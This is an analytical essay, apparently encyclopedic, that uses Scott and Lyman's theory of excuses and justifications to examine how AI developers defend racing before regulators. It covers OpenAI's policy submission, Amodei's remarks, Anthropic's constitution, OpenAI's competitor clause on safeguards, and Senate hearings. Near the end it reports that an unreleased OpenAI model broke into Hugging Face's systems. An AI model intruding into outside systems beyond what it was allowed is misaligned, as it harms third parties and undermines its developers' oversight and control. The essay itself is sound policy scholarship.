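# Race claims as accounts: how AI companies explain racing to regulators and the public

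## Scott and Lyman's theory of accounts

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, yet they continue to develop it quickly. A legislator may ask a chief executive why the company is hurrying to build something it calls dangerous. The usual answer is that a rival, most often China, would otherwise build it first. "Race" here means competition to build AI, between companies or between countries, and the race claim is the statement that a developer must move fast, or stay free of restrictions, because a rival would otherwise win.

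Whether the race claim is true depends on what rivals can build, what they intend, and how they would respond if one developer slowed down. Legislators can accept or reject the claim whether or not it is true. Sociologists have a theory of when people accept such explanations. Its central term is the account, a statement someone makes to explain conduct that others have questioned or might question.

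### What makes a statement an account

The American sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman gave the word this sense in *Accounts* (1968), which begins from a problem that sociologists associate with Thomas Hobbes: "How is society possible?" They looked for part of the answer in ordinary talk. People often fail to do what others expect, but most of these failures never grow into quarrels because somebody explains them. Talk can "repair the broken and restore the estranged", a phrase from *Accounts* that Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017) use in *Cooperative Accounts* as the starting point for their work on how people supply accounts for one another.

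Scott and Lyman define an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward ...". The behavior may be the speaker's own or somebody else's. A speaker who senses trouble may offer an account before anyone complains. The definition also covers the reasons people silently give themselves, but Scott and Lyman are mostly concerned with spoken accounts, especially those given face to face.

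An account differs from an explanation in that someone's standing is at issue. An engineer who tells a committee how a language model learns from text is explaining. If the same engineer tells the committee why the company released the model before its safety tests had ended, that is an account, because the committee asked out of suspicion that the company should have waited.

Routine conduct needs no account. Scott and Lyman remark that nobody in the America of their day asked married people why they kept a house and raised children, though the question would have made sense among the Nayars of Malabar, in south-west India. An American who insisted on asking would have seemed to be joking or ill. Demanding an account therefore treats the conduct as a departure from the normal. Few people ask why companies hurry new products to market, but an AI company faces the question because its own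 warnings make the hurry look strange.

### Excuses and justifications

Scott and Lyman divide accounts into justifications and excuses, a distinction they took from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was bad in the circumstances. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. Their example is a soldier who has killed in combat. He offers a justification if he says that the dead were enemies and deserved their fate, and an excuse if he grants that killing is wrong but says he was under orders and had to obey.

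The theory also drew on two earlier works. In 1940 the sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued that people interpret conduct through "vocabularies of motive", sets of reasons accepted in a given situation. In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza described the "techniques of neutralization" that juvenile delinquents used to defend what they had done. Scott and Lyman adopted four of these techniques as justifications, added two of their own, and classed a fifth technique, denial of responsibility, as an excuse. They presented the resulting list of ten excuses and justifications as provisional. Smith and Asher (1980) later applied the list to businesses, armies and public agencies in *Organizational Accounts*, and found an official version of nearly every entry.

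| Account | What the speaker maintains | An organization's version, after Smith and Asher |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse: accident | Chance, or a body that nobody fully controls, brought it about | An electric utility puts a price rise down to unusually cold weather |
| Excuse: defeasibility | The speaker lacked knowledge, or lacked free will | An army blames a defeat on poor information about the enemy |
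| Excuse: biological drives | Nature was stronger than choice | Bureaucracies are large and full of paperwork by nature, and clients must live with it |
| Excuse: scapegoating | The act was a response to someone else's behavior | Management shifts responsibility for misconduct to another party |
| Justification: denial of injury | Nobody came to harm, or nobody who matters | An airline tells environmentalists that jet noise is at acceptable levels |
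| Justification: denial of the victim | The injured party deserved it | Chicago police, facing charges of brutality at the 1968 Democratic convention, call most of the demonstrators shiftless |
| Justification: condemnation of the condemners | Others do the same or worse and go unpunished | A company officer tells a Senate committee that large bribes to foreign officials are standard practice |
| Justification: appeal to loyalties | The act served people to whom the speaker owes allegiance | The Central Intelligence Agency defends a cover-up of its agents' crimes on grounds of national security |
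| Justification: sad tale | A dismal past accounts for the present | School superintendents answer complaints about uneducated graduates with their schools' misfortunes |
| Justification: self-fulfillment | The act enriches the person who does it | A company accused of exploiting staff through picnics and bowling leagues replies that these raise morale |

Each type works under certain conditions. The plea of accident works because accidents are rare for any one person. Listeners have a rough sense of how often accidents happen, so someone who blames the traffic every morning soon stops being believed, and someone who keeps breaking things gets a reputation for clumsiness.

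Defeasibility, a legal term for the ways a charge can fail, is the type with the most parts. Scott and Lyman work through the question "Why did you make her cry?" The man asked can deny that he meant to, but people expect some foresight of one another, and the denial fails if anyone could have seen the tears coming. He can deny that he knew what would follow, which fails among people who know each other well. Or he can concede that the matter was serious and say that he had no way to judge how likely tears were. An AI company that has published warnings about its own product can hardly plead ignorance, so the weaker plea of uncertainty is about all it has left of this type.

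Audiences sometimes want a particular account. Scott and Lyman borrow a case from Oscar Lewis's ethnography of a Mexican family, in which a wife found red stains on her husband's shirt and he told her they were paint from work. She was furious. She later said she understood that one woman never satisfies a man, but she could not bear his taking her for a fool. She would have accepted an appeal to biological drives more readily than the story about paint.

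A justification admits that an act is generally wrong but claims that this occasion permits or even requires it. Scott and Lyman use the example of homicide law, under which a person may defend a killing as self-defense, as defense of other people's lives or property, or as action against a declared enemy of the state. Denial of the victim likewise depends on whom the audience thinks it acceptable to harm, and Scott and Lyman's list of the usual targets includes distant foes such as "communists" and "politicians".

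The same facts can support either a justification or an excuse. Someone who acted for a person they loved may say that loyalty made the act right, which is a justification. Or they may say that the act was wrong but that love, or fear of what the other person would do, left them no real choice. Scott and Lyman count that appeal to loyalties as an excuse. Telling which one a speaker has given requires close attention to wording, and this is also true of the race claim.

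### When an audience honors an account

An audience honors an account by accepting it, after which the questioning stops and the relationship continues. Scott and Lyman write that honoring "represents the restoration of equilibrium". The most common cases are trivial. When someone slips or says something foolish in company, a brief excuse is enough, and often the others cover for the person before they offer one.

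Whether an account is accepted depends largely on who hears it. A drug user's account may win sympathy among bohemians but not in court. Friends and relatives accept excuses that strangers would refuse. Ignorance of the rules is a good excuse in many settings, but courts reject it outright. Scott and Lyman quote the seventeenth-century jurist John Selden, who argued that if ignorance of the law excused anyone, everyone would plead it and nobody could refute the plea. By Selden's reasoning, an institution that hears the same excuse repeatedly has reason to refuse it even when it is true.

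Scott and Lyman, following the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, use the term "background expectancies" for the shared assumptions that underlie the differences between circles. These are things "everybody knows", and they make an account sound sensible. A dejected colleague who is asked what is wrong may answer "family problems", and the answer works because everybody knows that family problems depress people. It works equally well as an explanation of why the colleague drinks so much or has not married. The speaker need not believe the explanation, but knows that others can hardly claim not to understand it, so the questions end.

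In Scott and Lyman's theory, an account can be accepted without being true, because the audience compares it with common knowledge and seldom with the facts of the case. Smith and Asher found that many organizations' accounts were accepted even though they were inaccurate, fanciful or even nonsensical, and they advised researchers to look for the reason in cultural beliefs and values. Where the race claim succeeds, researchers would therefore look first at what legislators and voters already take for granted about rivals and about China.

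Listeners in different roles expect different accounts, and a competent speaker adjusts the account to the listener. A wife may sympathize with a husband who says he is depressed because his football team lost, but his employer would find the same account grotesque. The speaker's own position also limits which accounts listeners will accept. A millionaire who says he is depressed because he is a failure will puzzle his listeners, who take it for granted that millionaires are not failures.

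According to Scott and Lyman, an audience may refuse to honor an account because it is illegitimate, meaning that the act is too grave for it or that this audience does not accept that kind of reason. For example, people may forgive someone who carelessly let a pet turtle drown, but the same excuse would probably fail if a baby drowned through the same degree of carelessness. To illustrate the second ground, they cite young men who sold sex to other men and defended their masculinity within their circle by pointing to acts they refused to perform. People outside that circle did not accept the defense.

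An account is unreasonable if its stated grounds do not fit what the audience takes to be common knowledge. For example, a secretary explained that she had put her arm into a lit oven because voices had ordered her to, as a punishment for her evil nature, and her explanation became grounds for committing her to an asylum. Scott and Lyman hold that people who persist in unreasonable accounts tend to be labeled mentally ill. They also hold that patients can escape the worst parts of the label by agreeing with the psychiatrist, retelling their past to fit the psychiatrist's view, and gradually producing accounts that others find normal.

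Whether an audience rejects an account as unreasonable or as illegitimate helps predict what the speaker will do next. Evidence may help answer a charge that the account is unreasonable, since that dispute is about how the world works, but it does little for an account that the audience finds illegitimate. A legislator who thinks that no competitor's conduct could excuse a risk of mass death will not change position on hearing that the competitor is closer than expected.

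Whether an account is accepted depends on how it is delivered as well as what it says. A mother may not believe her daughter's excuse that a film ran long if the daughter looks flustered. Scott and Lyman also use the linguist Martin Joos's scale of five speech styles: intimate, casual, consultative, formal and frozen. In intimate speech, such as between lovers, a single word can be a complete account. Consultative speech supplies background that the listener may lack. A marijuana smoker might cite a published report on whether the drug is addictive, where a casual speaker would just say "don't be square". Formal speech suits courtrooms and audiences of more than about six. Strangers separated by a barrier use frozen speech, which is written or memorized beforehand, as when a prisoner of war gives only name, rank and number. A hostile listener can exploit the wrong choice of style. Children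 who swear while claiming that a playground fight was self-defense may be punished for the swearing instead of the fight.

Some occupations restrict what their members can admit. An executioner may say that he does the job out of duty, but his account fails if he says that killing attracts him. Society permits certain unpleasant work on condition that the people who do it show commitment to the role but no enjoyment of it. Scott and Lyman's point would also apply to a developer who tells a committee that the work is necessary and elsewhere describes it as a thrill.

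### Ways around the question

A speaker can also avoid giving an account. Someone of high rank may need no strategy to do so, since officers don't owe their soldiers reasons. For people without such rank, Scott and Lyman describe three strategies, which they credit to the sociologist Gregory Stone.

In mystification, the speaker admits to having disappointed the listener and implies that good reasons exist, but declines to give them, as in "It's a long story." A more elaborate form hints at secrets that would explain everything, as Sherlock Holmes does with Watson. Scott and Lyman note that doctors, lawyers and spies can all rely on knowledge that outsiders lack. In referral, the speaker sends the questioner to someone else, as when a patient points to the doctor or a subordinate to the boss. Identity switching changes the roles the parties hold toward each other. In another case from Lewis,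 a Mexican laborer comes home after a night of infidelity and his wife asks where he has been. He tells her that is no business of a wife. Speaking now as the mother of his children, she asks what kind of father he is. He answers that he is a man and she is a woman, implying that she can't understand.

As in this quarrel, Scott and Lyman believe, anyone giving an account has to cast both speaker and listener in roles, and the listener may refuse the one assigned. They illustrate this bargaining over roles with an interview between a Soviet social worker and Lyuba, a nineteen-year-old woman whose husband has left her. When she mentions that her parents disapproved of the marriage, the social worker tries to treat her as a child. She objects that she has her own room and earns two hundred rubles, and he gives up. A speaker who has been accepted in one role and later wants another may also have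 to account for the switch, which casts doubt on whether the speaker was sincere in the first.

A chief executive testifying before a legislative committee can speak as a merchant, as a scientist worried about the product's dangers, or as a defender of the country against a foreign power. The race claim fits the last role best. It also lets legislators act as fellow defenders, a role many of them may prefer to that of regulator.

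### From two speakers to a company and a committee

Scott and Lyman wrote mainly about individuals, though they saw that organizations supply their members with accounts. A clerk who cites the rules gives a reasonable account, because everybody knows that people follow rules. The Nazi war crimes trials showed that this account is not accepted when the act is grave enough. Applying the theory to a company under questioning requires a clearer picture of the sequence of events and of the body asking the questions.

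The psychologist Peter Schönbach defined an account as "an answer to an explicit or implicit question guided by a normative expectation". He divided the episode around an account into four phases, which Orbuch (1992) summarizes in a review of his *Account Episodes*. In the first phase, the failure, an actor appears at least partly responsible for violating an expectation. A mild or severe reproach follows, and the actor then gives an excuse or a justification. Finally, the opponent evaluates the account, the failure in light of the account, or the actor's character in light of both. Schönbach and his colleagues tested the phases in more than a dozen studies, but most participants dealt with strangers. Orbuch regrets this because real accounts usually pass between people who share a history and a future. Companies and their regulators share both.

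Poulson and colleagues object that Scott and Lyman's sequence, in which one person offers an account and the other accepts or rejects it, misses how often the questioner supplies the account. One of them had accompanied game wardens in Virginia, who met a hunter dragging a deer without the legally required tag. The warden told him that the first thing he had to remember was to tag his deer. The hunter replied that he had been thinking about getting the meat out of the heat and that the tag had not crossed his mind until he saw the wardens. The warden's word "remember" had given him the excuse of forgetfulness, a plea of defeasibility. Poulson and colleagues suggest that people with more power are freer to propose, amend and reject accounts in this way. A legislator who asks a witness whether a slowdown would help China is likewise supplying an account for the witness to adopt.

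The most useful definition of the questioning body comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, "the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences". Consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose any, and they range from fines and vetoes to the embarrassment of answering before television cameras. A press release or blog post meets almost none of these conditions, because it is addressed to nobody in particular and its author can ignore the replies. A legislative committee meets them much better, even if it must leave penalties to the full chamber or an agency.

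Bovens was writing about European public institutions, and his scheme fits private AI companies imperfectly, partly because of timing. He treats accountability as retrospective, as does *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. Companies usually make the race claim before any catastrophe and often before any law. It is a prospective account, given before harm has happened to head off blame or restriction. Bovens does allow for similar cases, such as ministers who must defend their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for negotiations in Brussels. Smith and Asher go further and include among organizational accounts the "disclaimers" with which a speaker defuses trouble in advance. Their example is a gas company whose spokesman tells a Senate committee that it will have to bend a few "minor" safety rules to ensure enough fuel. Early accounts also seem to help in everyday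 talk. Stivers, Chalfoun and Rossi (2024), in *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, found that people are more likely to reproach a breach of conversational norms when the offender gives no account for it.

According to Smith and Asher, an organization's officers first assess the crisis and ask whether the audience can hurt them. They then choose a type of account, a style and a medium, or decide to give no account, since an audience can use whatever they disclose against them. They watch the response and, if the account fails, rework it and try again, sometimes many times. Smith and Asher contend that an organization is likely to give accounts only to audiences with power over its existence. If they are right, the race claim should be most elaborate where companies face a real threat of legislation.

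Applying the theory to politics instead of conversation raises three problems. The first is that a political account often has several audiences at once. Scott and Lyman's speaker tells his wife one thing and his employer another, and Smith and Asher expect a business to explain a fall in profits differently to investors, customers, competitors and union officials. Public testimony reaches all of these groups together. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because forums apply different criteria and are likely to judge the same conduct differently. An account may satisfy a committee concerned with defense but not one concerned with consumers, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the" audience has honored it.

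The theory is also harder to apply to companies because they prepare their accounts in advance. A husband explaining himself at his front door can watch his wife's face and change what he says, but a company's written testimony is close to the frozen style, fixed before the audience has reacted. The negotiation over identities that takes a few minutes in Lyuba's interview may stretch over months of hearings and letters. It is also harder to say whose account it is. Bovens notes that large organizations usually send their highest official to answer for the conduct of many people. The chief executive's reasons for racing may not be those of the engineers or the investors.

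The hardest problem is that often no single listener exists to honor the account. *Public accounts*, an analysis of letters to newspapers defending sports teams' use of Native American symbols, found mostly justifications, including denials of injury and assertions of benefit. The writers were addressing a public, which can't show acceptance as one listener would, by nodding and changing the subject. A committee at least leaves a record of whether its members press the point, drop it, or repeat the claim as their own. Even then, silence is poor evidence of acceptance. Scott and Lyman describe guests who let a dubious story pass to keep a party pleasant, and listeners who hold back a challenge to keep the speaker talking. Legislators can have either motive. A friendly reception also doesn't settle the consequences. The warden in Virginia gave the hunter his excuse, let him keep the deer, and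 told the researcher afterwards that the hunter seemed a good guy, but still wrote him a citation.

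## What a race claim asserts, and whether it excuses or justifies

A full race claim has three premises: a rival is trying to win, the rival will succeed if we slow down, and the rival's victory would be worse than ours. The conclusion is that our speed, or our freedom from a rule, is warranted. Speakers usually state only a premise or two and let the audience fill in the rest from what it already takes for granted, so "What about China?" can stand for the whole argument.

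If the rival is trying to win but cannot catch up, nobody needs to hurry. If it would catch up but then behave much as the company would, the company has only a commercial reason to hurry, which may satisfy its shareholders but not a legislator worried about catastrophe. Even when all three premises are true, hurrying is justified only if beating the rival prevents more harm than rushing adds.

Whether a company should hurry can depend on how much harm its own hurried victory would do. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of winning if it hurries and a 60 percent chance if it takes care, and that the expected harm is 100 if the rival wins and 10 if the company wins carefully. Taking care then leads to an average harm of 46 (60 percent of 10 plus 40 percent of 100). If the expected harm from a hurried victory is 20, hurrying leads to an average harm of 36 and is the better choice. If it is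 40, the average rises to 52, and the company should take care, even though the rival is trying to win, would gain from the delay and would do more harm. The example assumes the rival's speed is fixed, but a real rival might hurry because the company does.

### Versions of the claim

Speakers make the claim in several versions, which need different premises and belong to different types of account.

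| Version | What has to be true | What the speaker maintains | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will be built anyway" | Others will finish the technology whatever we do | Building it may be bad, but our part makes no difference | Excuse |
| "We cannot stop alone" | A rival is trying to win and would succeed if only we slowed | The pace is bad, but competition sets it | Excuse |
| "Better us than them" | A rival is trying to win, would succeed if we slowed, and would do worse with the victory | The pace is right in these circumstances | Justification |
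| "This rule would hand them the lead" | The same, and the rule would slow us without binding the rival | Freedom from the rule serves the country | Justification |
| "They have weaker safeguards" | A competitor has already released a comparably dangerous system with less protection | Relaxing our safeguards now would add little harm | Justification, if the speaker denies that it does harm |

A company can say "it will be built anyway" without claiming that its rivals are worse, or even naming them. The claim explains why the company takes part but cannot explain why it hurries. If the technology will arrive at the same time and in the same form whatever the company does, hurrying achieves nothing. To defend its speed, the company has to add that it matters who finishes first, which turns the claim into "better us than them".

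A speaker who says "we cannot stop alone" claims limited free will, which is a form of defeasibility, and usually also places some blame on the rival. Listeners can test this excuse, because someone who hurries only because others do should welcome a rule that slows everybody. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes the remedy the excuse implies, "pacing the frontier" through collective action among the leading developers, together with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. If a company says it is compelled to race but opposes every rule that would bind its competitors, its audience has reason to doubt the excuse.

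A speaker who says "better us than them" accepts responsibility for choosing to race and says the choice was right because victory will serve democracy, safety or the nation. This is close to an appeal to loyalties, which, as Scott and Lyman noted, becomes an excuse once the speaker admits wrong and pleads coercion. For example, "We owe it to the country to win" is a justification, while "Nobody should be building this so fast, but our duty to the country leaves us no choice" is an excuse, even though the country and the rival are the same.

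### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In March 2025 Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, submitted the company's response to a White House request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) begins by quoting an executive order in which President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance". The first value Lehane cites is therefore one the White House had already proclaimed.

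Two of the three premises appear in the opening paragraph. The first is that a rival is trying to win, since the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The second is that the rival's victory would be worse. Lehane says the plan can ensure that American AI "built on democratic principles" prevails over "autocratic, authoritarian AI", but at this point only the adjectives support the premise. Lehane later supports it with three complaints about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn wide attention that winter: Chinese law obliges it to hand over user data, the government could compel it to manipulate its models, and the models more readily give instructions for identity fraud and theft of intellectual property. These are reasons to distrust a Chinese supplier today, but they are little evidence of what would follow if China were first to artificial general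 intelligence (AGI), the prospect Lehane raises at the start.

The remaining premise, that China would succeed if America slowed, rests mainly on R1. Lehane grants that its reasoning abilities are "at best on par with several US models" but takes its release as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Lehane then lists four Chinese advantages. China can marshal data, energy, talent and money by command, and it can press its systems on countries that want its infrastructure funds. The other two advantages come from what democracies themselves do. American states pass AI laws that are easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones, and democratic countries leave it unclear whether developers may train on copyrighted work. Lehane hedges the point about state laws, saying that they "could" impose burdens that "may" hinder competitiveness.

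Lehane concludes from this that the federal government should relieve companies of the 781 AI bills that states had introduced that year, in return for voluntary cooperation with a federal office. Participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane's example is California's SB 1047, a safety bill. To support this conclusion, Lehane would have to show that state safety rules delay American developers enough to lose them the lead, but Lehane gives no estimate of the delay.

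Lehane's boldest claim is about fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Lehane writes that if American developers lose this protection while Chinese developers can use any data, "the race for AI is effectively over". A few pages earlier, Lehane described the American lead as narrowing, but this claim makes it depend entirely on one legal doctrine. Lehane also contends that restricting American companies would do little for authors, because Chinese developers probably have the same data already. This applies the "it will happen anyway" argument to writers and artists, and it serves as a denial of injury within a larger justification.

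Lehane never says that OpenAI would prefer to go slower. His submission mostly asserts benefits, a kind of justification that also appeared in the newspaper letters studied in *Public accounts*. In one sentence, he names "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" as the two threats to people's freedom to use AGI. The argument suited an administration that had asked how to keep America dominant. It offers almost nothing to a reader who fears the technology itself, because it treats speed as a good that needs no apology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the same competition in the Senate that May.

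### Amodei's "absolutely correct"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a very different account in early 2025 to Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. People concerned with AI safety, including Amodei, had warned for years about racing. Schneider asked, almost reproachfully, how Amodei had come to support export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

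Amodei began by denying the conflict: "The two things aren't really opposed." If the United States and China were neck and neck, he said, each would find it rational to keep pushing because the technology has so much economic and military value. This much could support an excuse, since the situation drives both parties. Amodei then discussed American bills meant to measure or restrict the risks of AI, and the objection that if America slows down, China will jump ahead and win. He called that argument "absolutely correct."

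In this remark, Amodei accepts the central premise of opponents of legislation, and taken alone it sounds like a case against regulation. But he went on to say that the country must "somehow" also protect itself against the systems it builds. He proposed to do both by using export controls to hold China back, which would change the facts that made the argument correct. With a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead.

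Lehane and Amodei both argue from the premise that China would win if America slowed down, but they use it differently. Lehane treats the premise as fixed and asks for fewer rules. Amodei thinks it holds only while America's lead is small, and that policy should try to widen the lead until it no longer does. Once the lead is large enough, the race claim is no longer a reason to refuse a safety rule that would cause a delay shorter than the lead. A legislator who accepts Amodei's version therefore accepts the race claim only until the lead is large enough, but nobody has said how large that is or who would certify it.

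Amodei conceded that the plan "may be futile", that some acceleration would be necessary, and that the more of it there is, "the less time you have to be careful". The only reasons Amodei gave for thinking China's victory would be worse were that authoritarian countries would not use powerful AI well, that their systems might be unsafe, and that they might dominate the United States. Most of these reasons concern the rival's character, which the audience could be expected to accept without argument.

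Two other answers limit the claim. Asked about competitors in the West, Amodei pointed out that one law can bind them all: "If someone passes a law, we have to follow it." The plea that a company cannot stop alone is therefore much weaker when its rival is subject to the same law, because the legislature hearing the plea can make both stop. By contrast, Amodei saw "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China. Very strong evidence that AI threatened every country might still bring the two governments together, and Amodei told people who want a pause that producing it should be their "number one task". In an account, the person questioned about risky conduct normally has to show that it was acceptable, but here the questioners have to show that it is not.

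### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Anthropic describes its own position in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The passage opens with the accusation that the company believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and yet is building it, which Anthropic calls a "peculiar position". Anthropic then gives its account, calling this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it reasons, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

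The sentence about AI coming regardless has the form "it will be built anyway", which on its own would be an excuse. Here a justification depends on it. Because somebody will build the technology, the company can do good by being among the builders. The rivals are whichever developers care less about safety, who may well be American, and China is not mentioned. The premise that the rivals' victory would be worse therefore depends on a comparison between companies. An outsider would have to judge that from each company's conduct and could not rely on common knowledge about authoritarian governments.

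Anthropic calls taking part a "calculated bet". A bet can lose, so the company does not promise that taking part will turn out well. "Calculated" implies that it has weighed the odds, but the passage gives neither the odds nor the stakes. A bet on a technology that could cause a catastrophe also risks other people's lives, not only the bettor's own money. An audience that accepts the reasoning could still find the account illegitimate, on the ground that nobody had authorized the company to place the bet.

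Later in the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. It says that competition and lack of time shape its work. Anthropic does not use these pressures as an excuse, though most speakers who describe them go on to say they had little choice. It writes that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

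### Why speakers combine the two, and what it costs

Companies that have published warnings about AI can hardly justify racing with as few reservations as Lehane does, because their warnings would make no sense if the speed were simply good. A pure excuse would not work either, because investors, recruits and defense officials want to hear that the company's victory is worth something. So these companies say that the race is regrettable and that, given the race, the right people should win it. Each audience can accept the claim it prefers, and the company can fall back on the second if listeners reject the first.

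The drawback of an excuse is that it concedes that the act is bad. Once an executive has told a committee that nobody ought to build this technology at the present pace, any member can quote that statement in support of a bill to slow development. If the rival later falls far behind or agrees to limits, the justification that it might win loses its force, but the admission that the pace is dangerous remains on the record.

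The excuse and the justification also weaken each other. If Scott and Lyman's soldier said both that the enemy was guilty and that he was following orders, listeners might wonder why he needed orders to do what was right. A company has the same difficulty when it says both that competition leaves it no choice and that its leadership benefits the world. A hostile listener can also combine the excuse's admission that the act is bad with the justification's acceptance of responsibility, and treat the two as a confession.

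A speaker can reduce the damage by regretting one thing and defending another. Amodei regretted the race between two equally matched powers but defended an American lead. These positions are consistent as long as the lead gives time for caution. If a company gains the lead and uses all of it to go faster, its regret over the race no longer explains anything it does.

### When the rival is another company

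OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a race claim written as a rule. The framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards those abilities require. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat.

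When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of its framework, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism. The framework itself is narrower than the statement suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released or developed such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to prove that they are.

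The clause is based on what the framework calls marginal risk, the danger that one more system adds to the danger already present. Once a would-be attacker can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give it. This reasoning does not depend on winning the race. As worded, the clause is a denial of injury and therefore a justification. It would be an excuse if OpenAI said that weaker safeguards were wrong but that competition had forced it to adopt them.

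The conditions partly address the worry that each company will treat another's carelessness as permission. OpenAI adopted the last of them to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Yet the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor demands less when the competitor is more careless. If every other developer adopted the same clause, all of them could settle just above the least careful one. The main barrier to that is the requirement about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement. The company's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not attach the clause's conditions to that judgment.

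OpenAI may change or drop this clause. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it named Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Its passages on accepting risk require the company to withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high until further measures reduce it, and they make no allowance for what competitors have done.

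### Accounts given in advance

Almost all of these statements are prospective accounts. The sociologists John Hewitt and Randall Stokes studied everyday talk of this kind in *Disclaimers* (1975). Speakers use an ordinary account to repair a breach after the event, and a disclaimer, in Hewitt and Stokes's sense, to ask listeners to agree in advance not to hold a coming act against them.

Hewitt and Stokes distinguished five kinds of disclaimer, several of which recur in the companies' texts. In hedging, the speaker signals that the statement may be wrong and that little depends on it ("I'm no expert, but"). Amodei's remark that the export-control plan might be futile is partly a hedge, though a great deal depends on the plan. In credentialing, a speaker who expects an unfavorable label claims a quality incompatible with it, as Anthropic does when it presents itself as a developer focused on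 safety. In a cognitive disclaimer, the speaker assures listeners that what follows may sound strange but the speaker has not lost touch with reality. Anthropic does this when it admits that its position is peculiar. With a sin license, the speaker admits that an act will break a rule and asks permission to break it this once. OpenAI's clause on competitors resembles one, since the company uses it to tell the public in advance when it might relax its own requirements. The fifth kind is a plea to withhold judgment until the speaker has finished. The race claim can become such a plea, lasting years, if companies ask legislators to wait until the competition is over.

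A race claim is harder to check than an account of something that has already happened. The wife who rejected the story about paint could compare it with the stain on the shirt. A committee hearing a race claim has no such evidence, because neither the catastrophe the company is risking nor the rival's victory it says it is preventing has occurred. The committee therefore cannot settle how grave the act is, although gravity determines whether an audience will consider an excuse at all, as in the examples of the drowned turtle and the drowned baby. It has to weigh one forecast against another, and it will tend to rely on what it already believes about the rival.

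Later events may not do much to test the claim. If legislators accept it and the rival loses, the company can credit its own speed. If the rival wins, the company can say it needed more freedom than it got. Either way, no one sees what would have happened under the rule the legislature declined to pass. If the worst outcomes the companies themselves warn about occurred, there might be no later hearing to review the claim.

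Some parts of a prospective account can be checked. Lehane tied China's ambitions to a specific year, 2030. Amodei expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, so a legislator can ask in each of those years how wide the lead is and what the companies have done with it. OpenAI's clause depends on whether a competitor's system exists.

The ordinary test also applies again when something goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI had to answer for an incident in which one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold. Jakob Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, mentioned other developers at the briefing, but as a reason to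 "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

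## How race claims are received in congressional hearings

Senators never say outright that they accept an account, so readers of a hearing transcript have to infer it from what the senators say next.

### Signs of acceptance and refusal

The simplest sign that a senator accepts a race claim is that they drop the question it answered. For example, a senator might ask why a company releases its models so quickly, hear the witness bring up China, and move on to electricity prices. A senator may also repeat the claim as fact, or state it before any witness has spoken. One whose follow-up questions are only about how America can win has accepted that there is a race and that winning is worth the risk.

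A senator can refuse the claim by returning to the original question or disputing a premise, for instance by asking how many weeks a safety test takes and how many weeks ahead America is. In Scott and Lyman's terms, this senator suspects that the account is unreasonable. A senator who says that no rival's behavior could excuse the danger finds the account illegitimate. Many responses accept only part of the claim, because a senator can agree that America must stay ahead and still deny that a particular rule would prevent it.

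Silence is even weaker evidence that a listener accepts a race claim in a hearing than in conversation, because senators usually get about five minutes each and some come and go between meetings. They can also send questions afterwards, so a subject missing from the transcript may appear in the written answers. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, said that five minutes would not be enough and that she would submit more in writing.

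Acceptance also doesn't prove that the witness persuaded anyone. If a senator already believed in the race before the testimony, the claim fitted the senator's background expectancies, which the company may have had no part in forming. A senator who repeats the claim only after hearing it would be better evidence of persuasion, especially if that senator used to think otherwise.

### What senators and witnesses shared in 2023 and 2024

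A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, while Democrats controlled the Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) searched all 15 hours for beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then used thematic coding, which involved labeling statements, usually about three lines long, and grouping them by subject.

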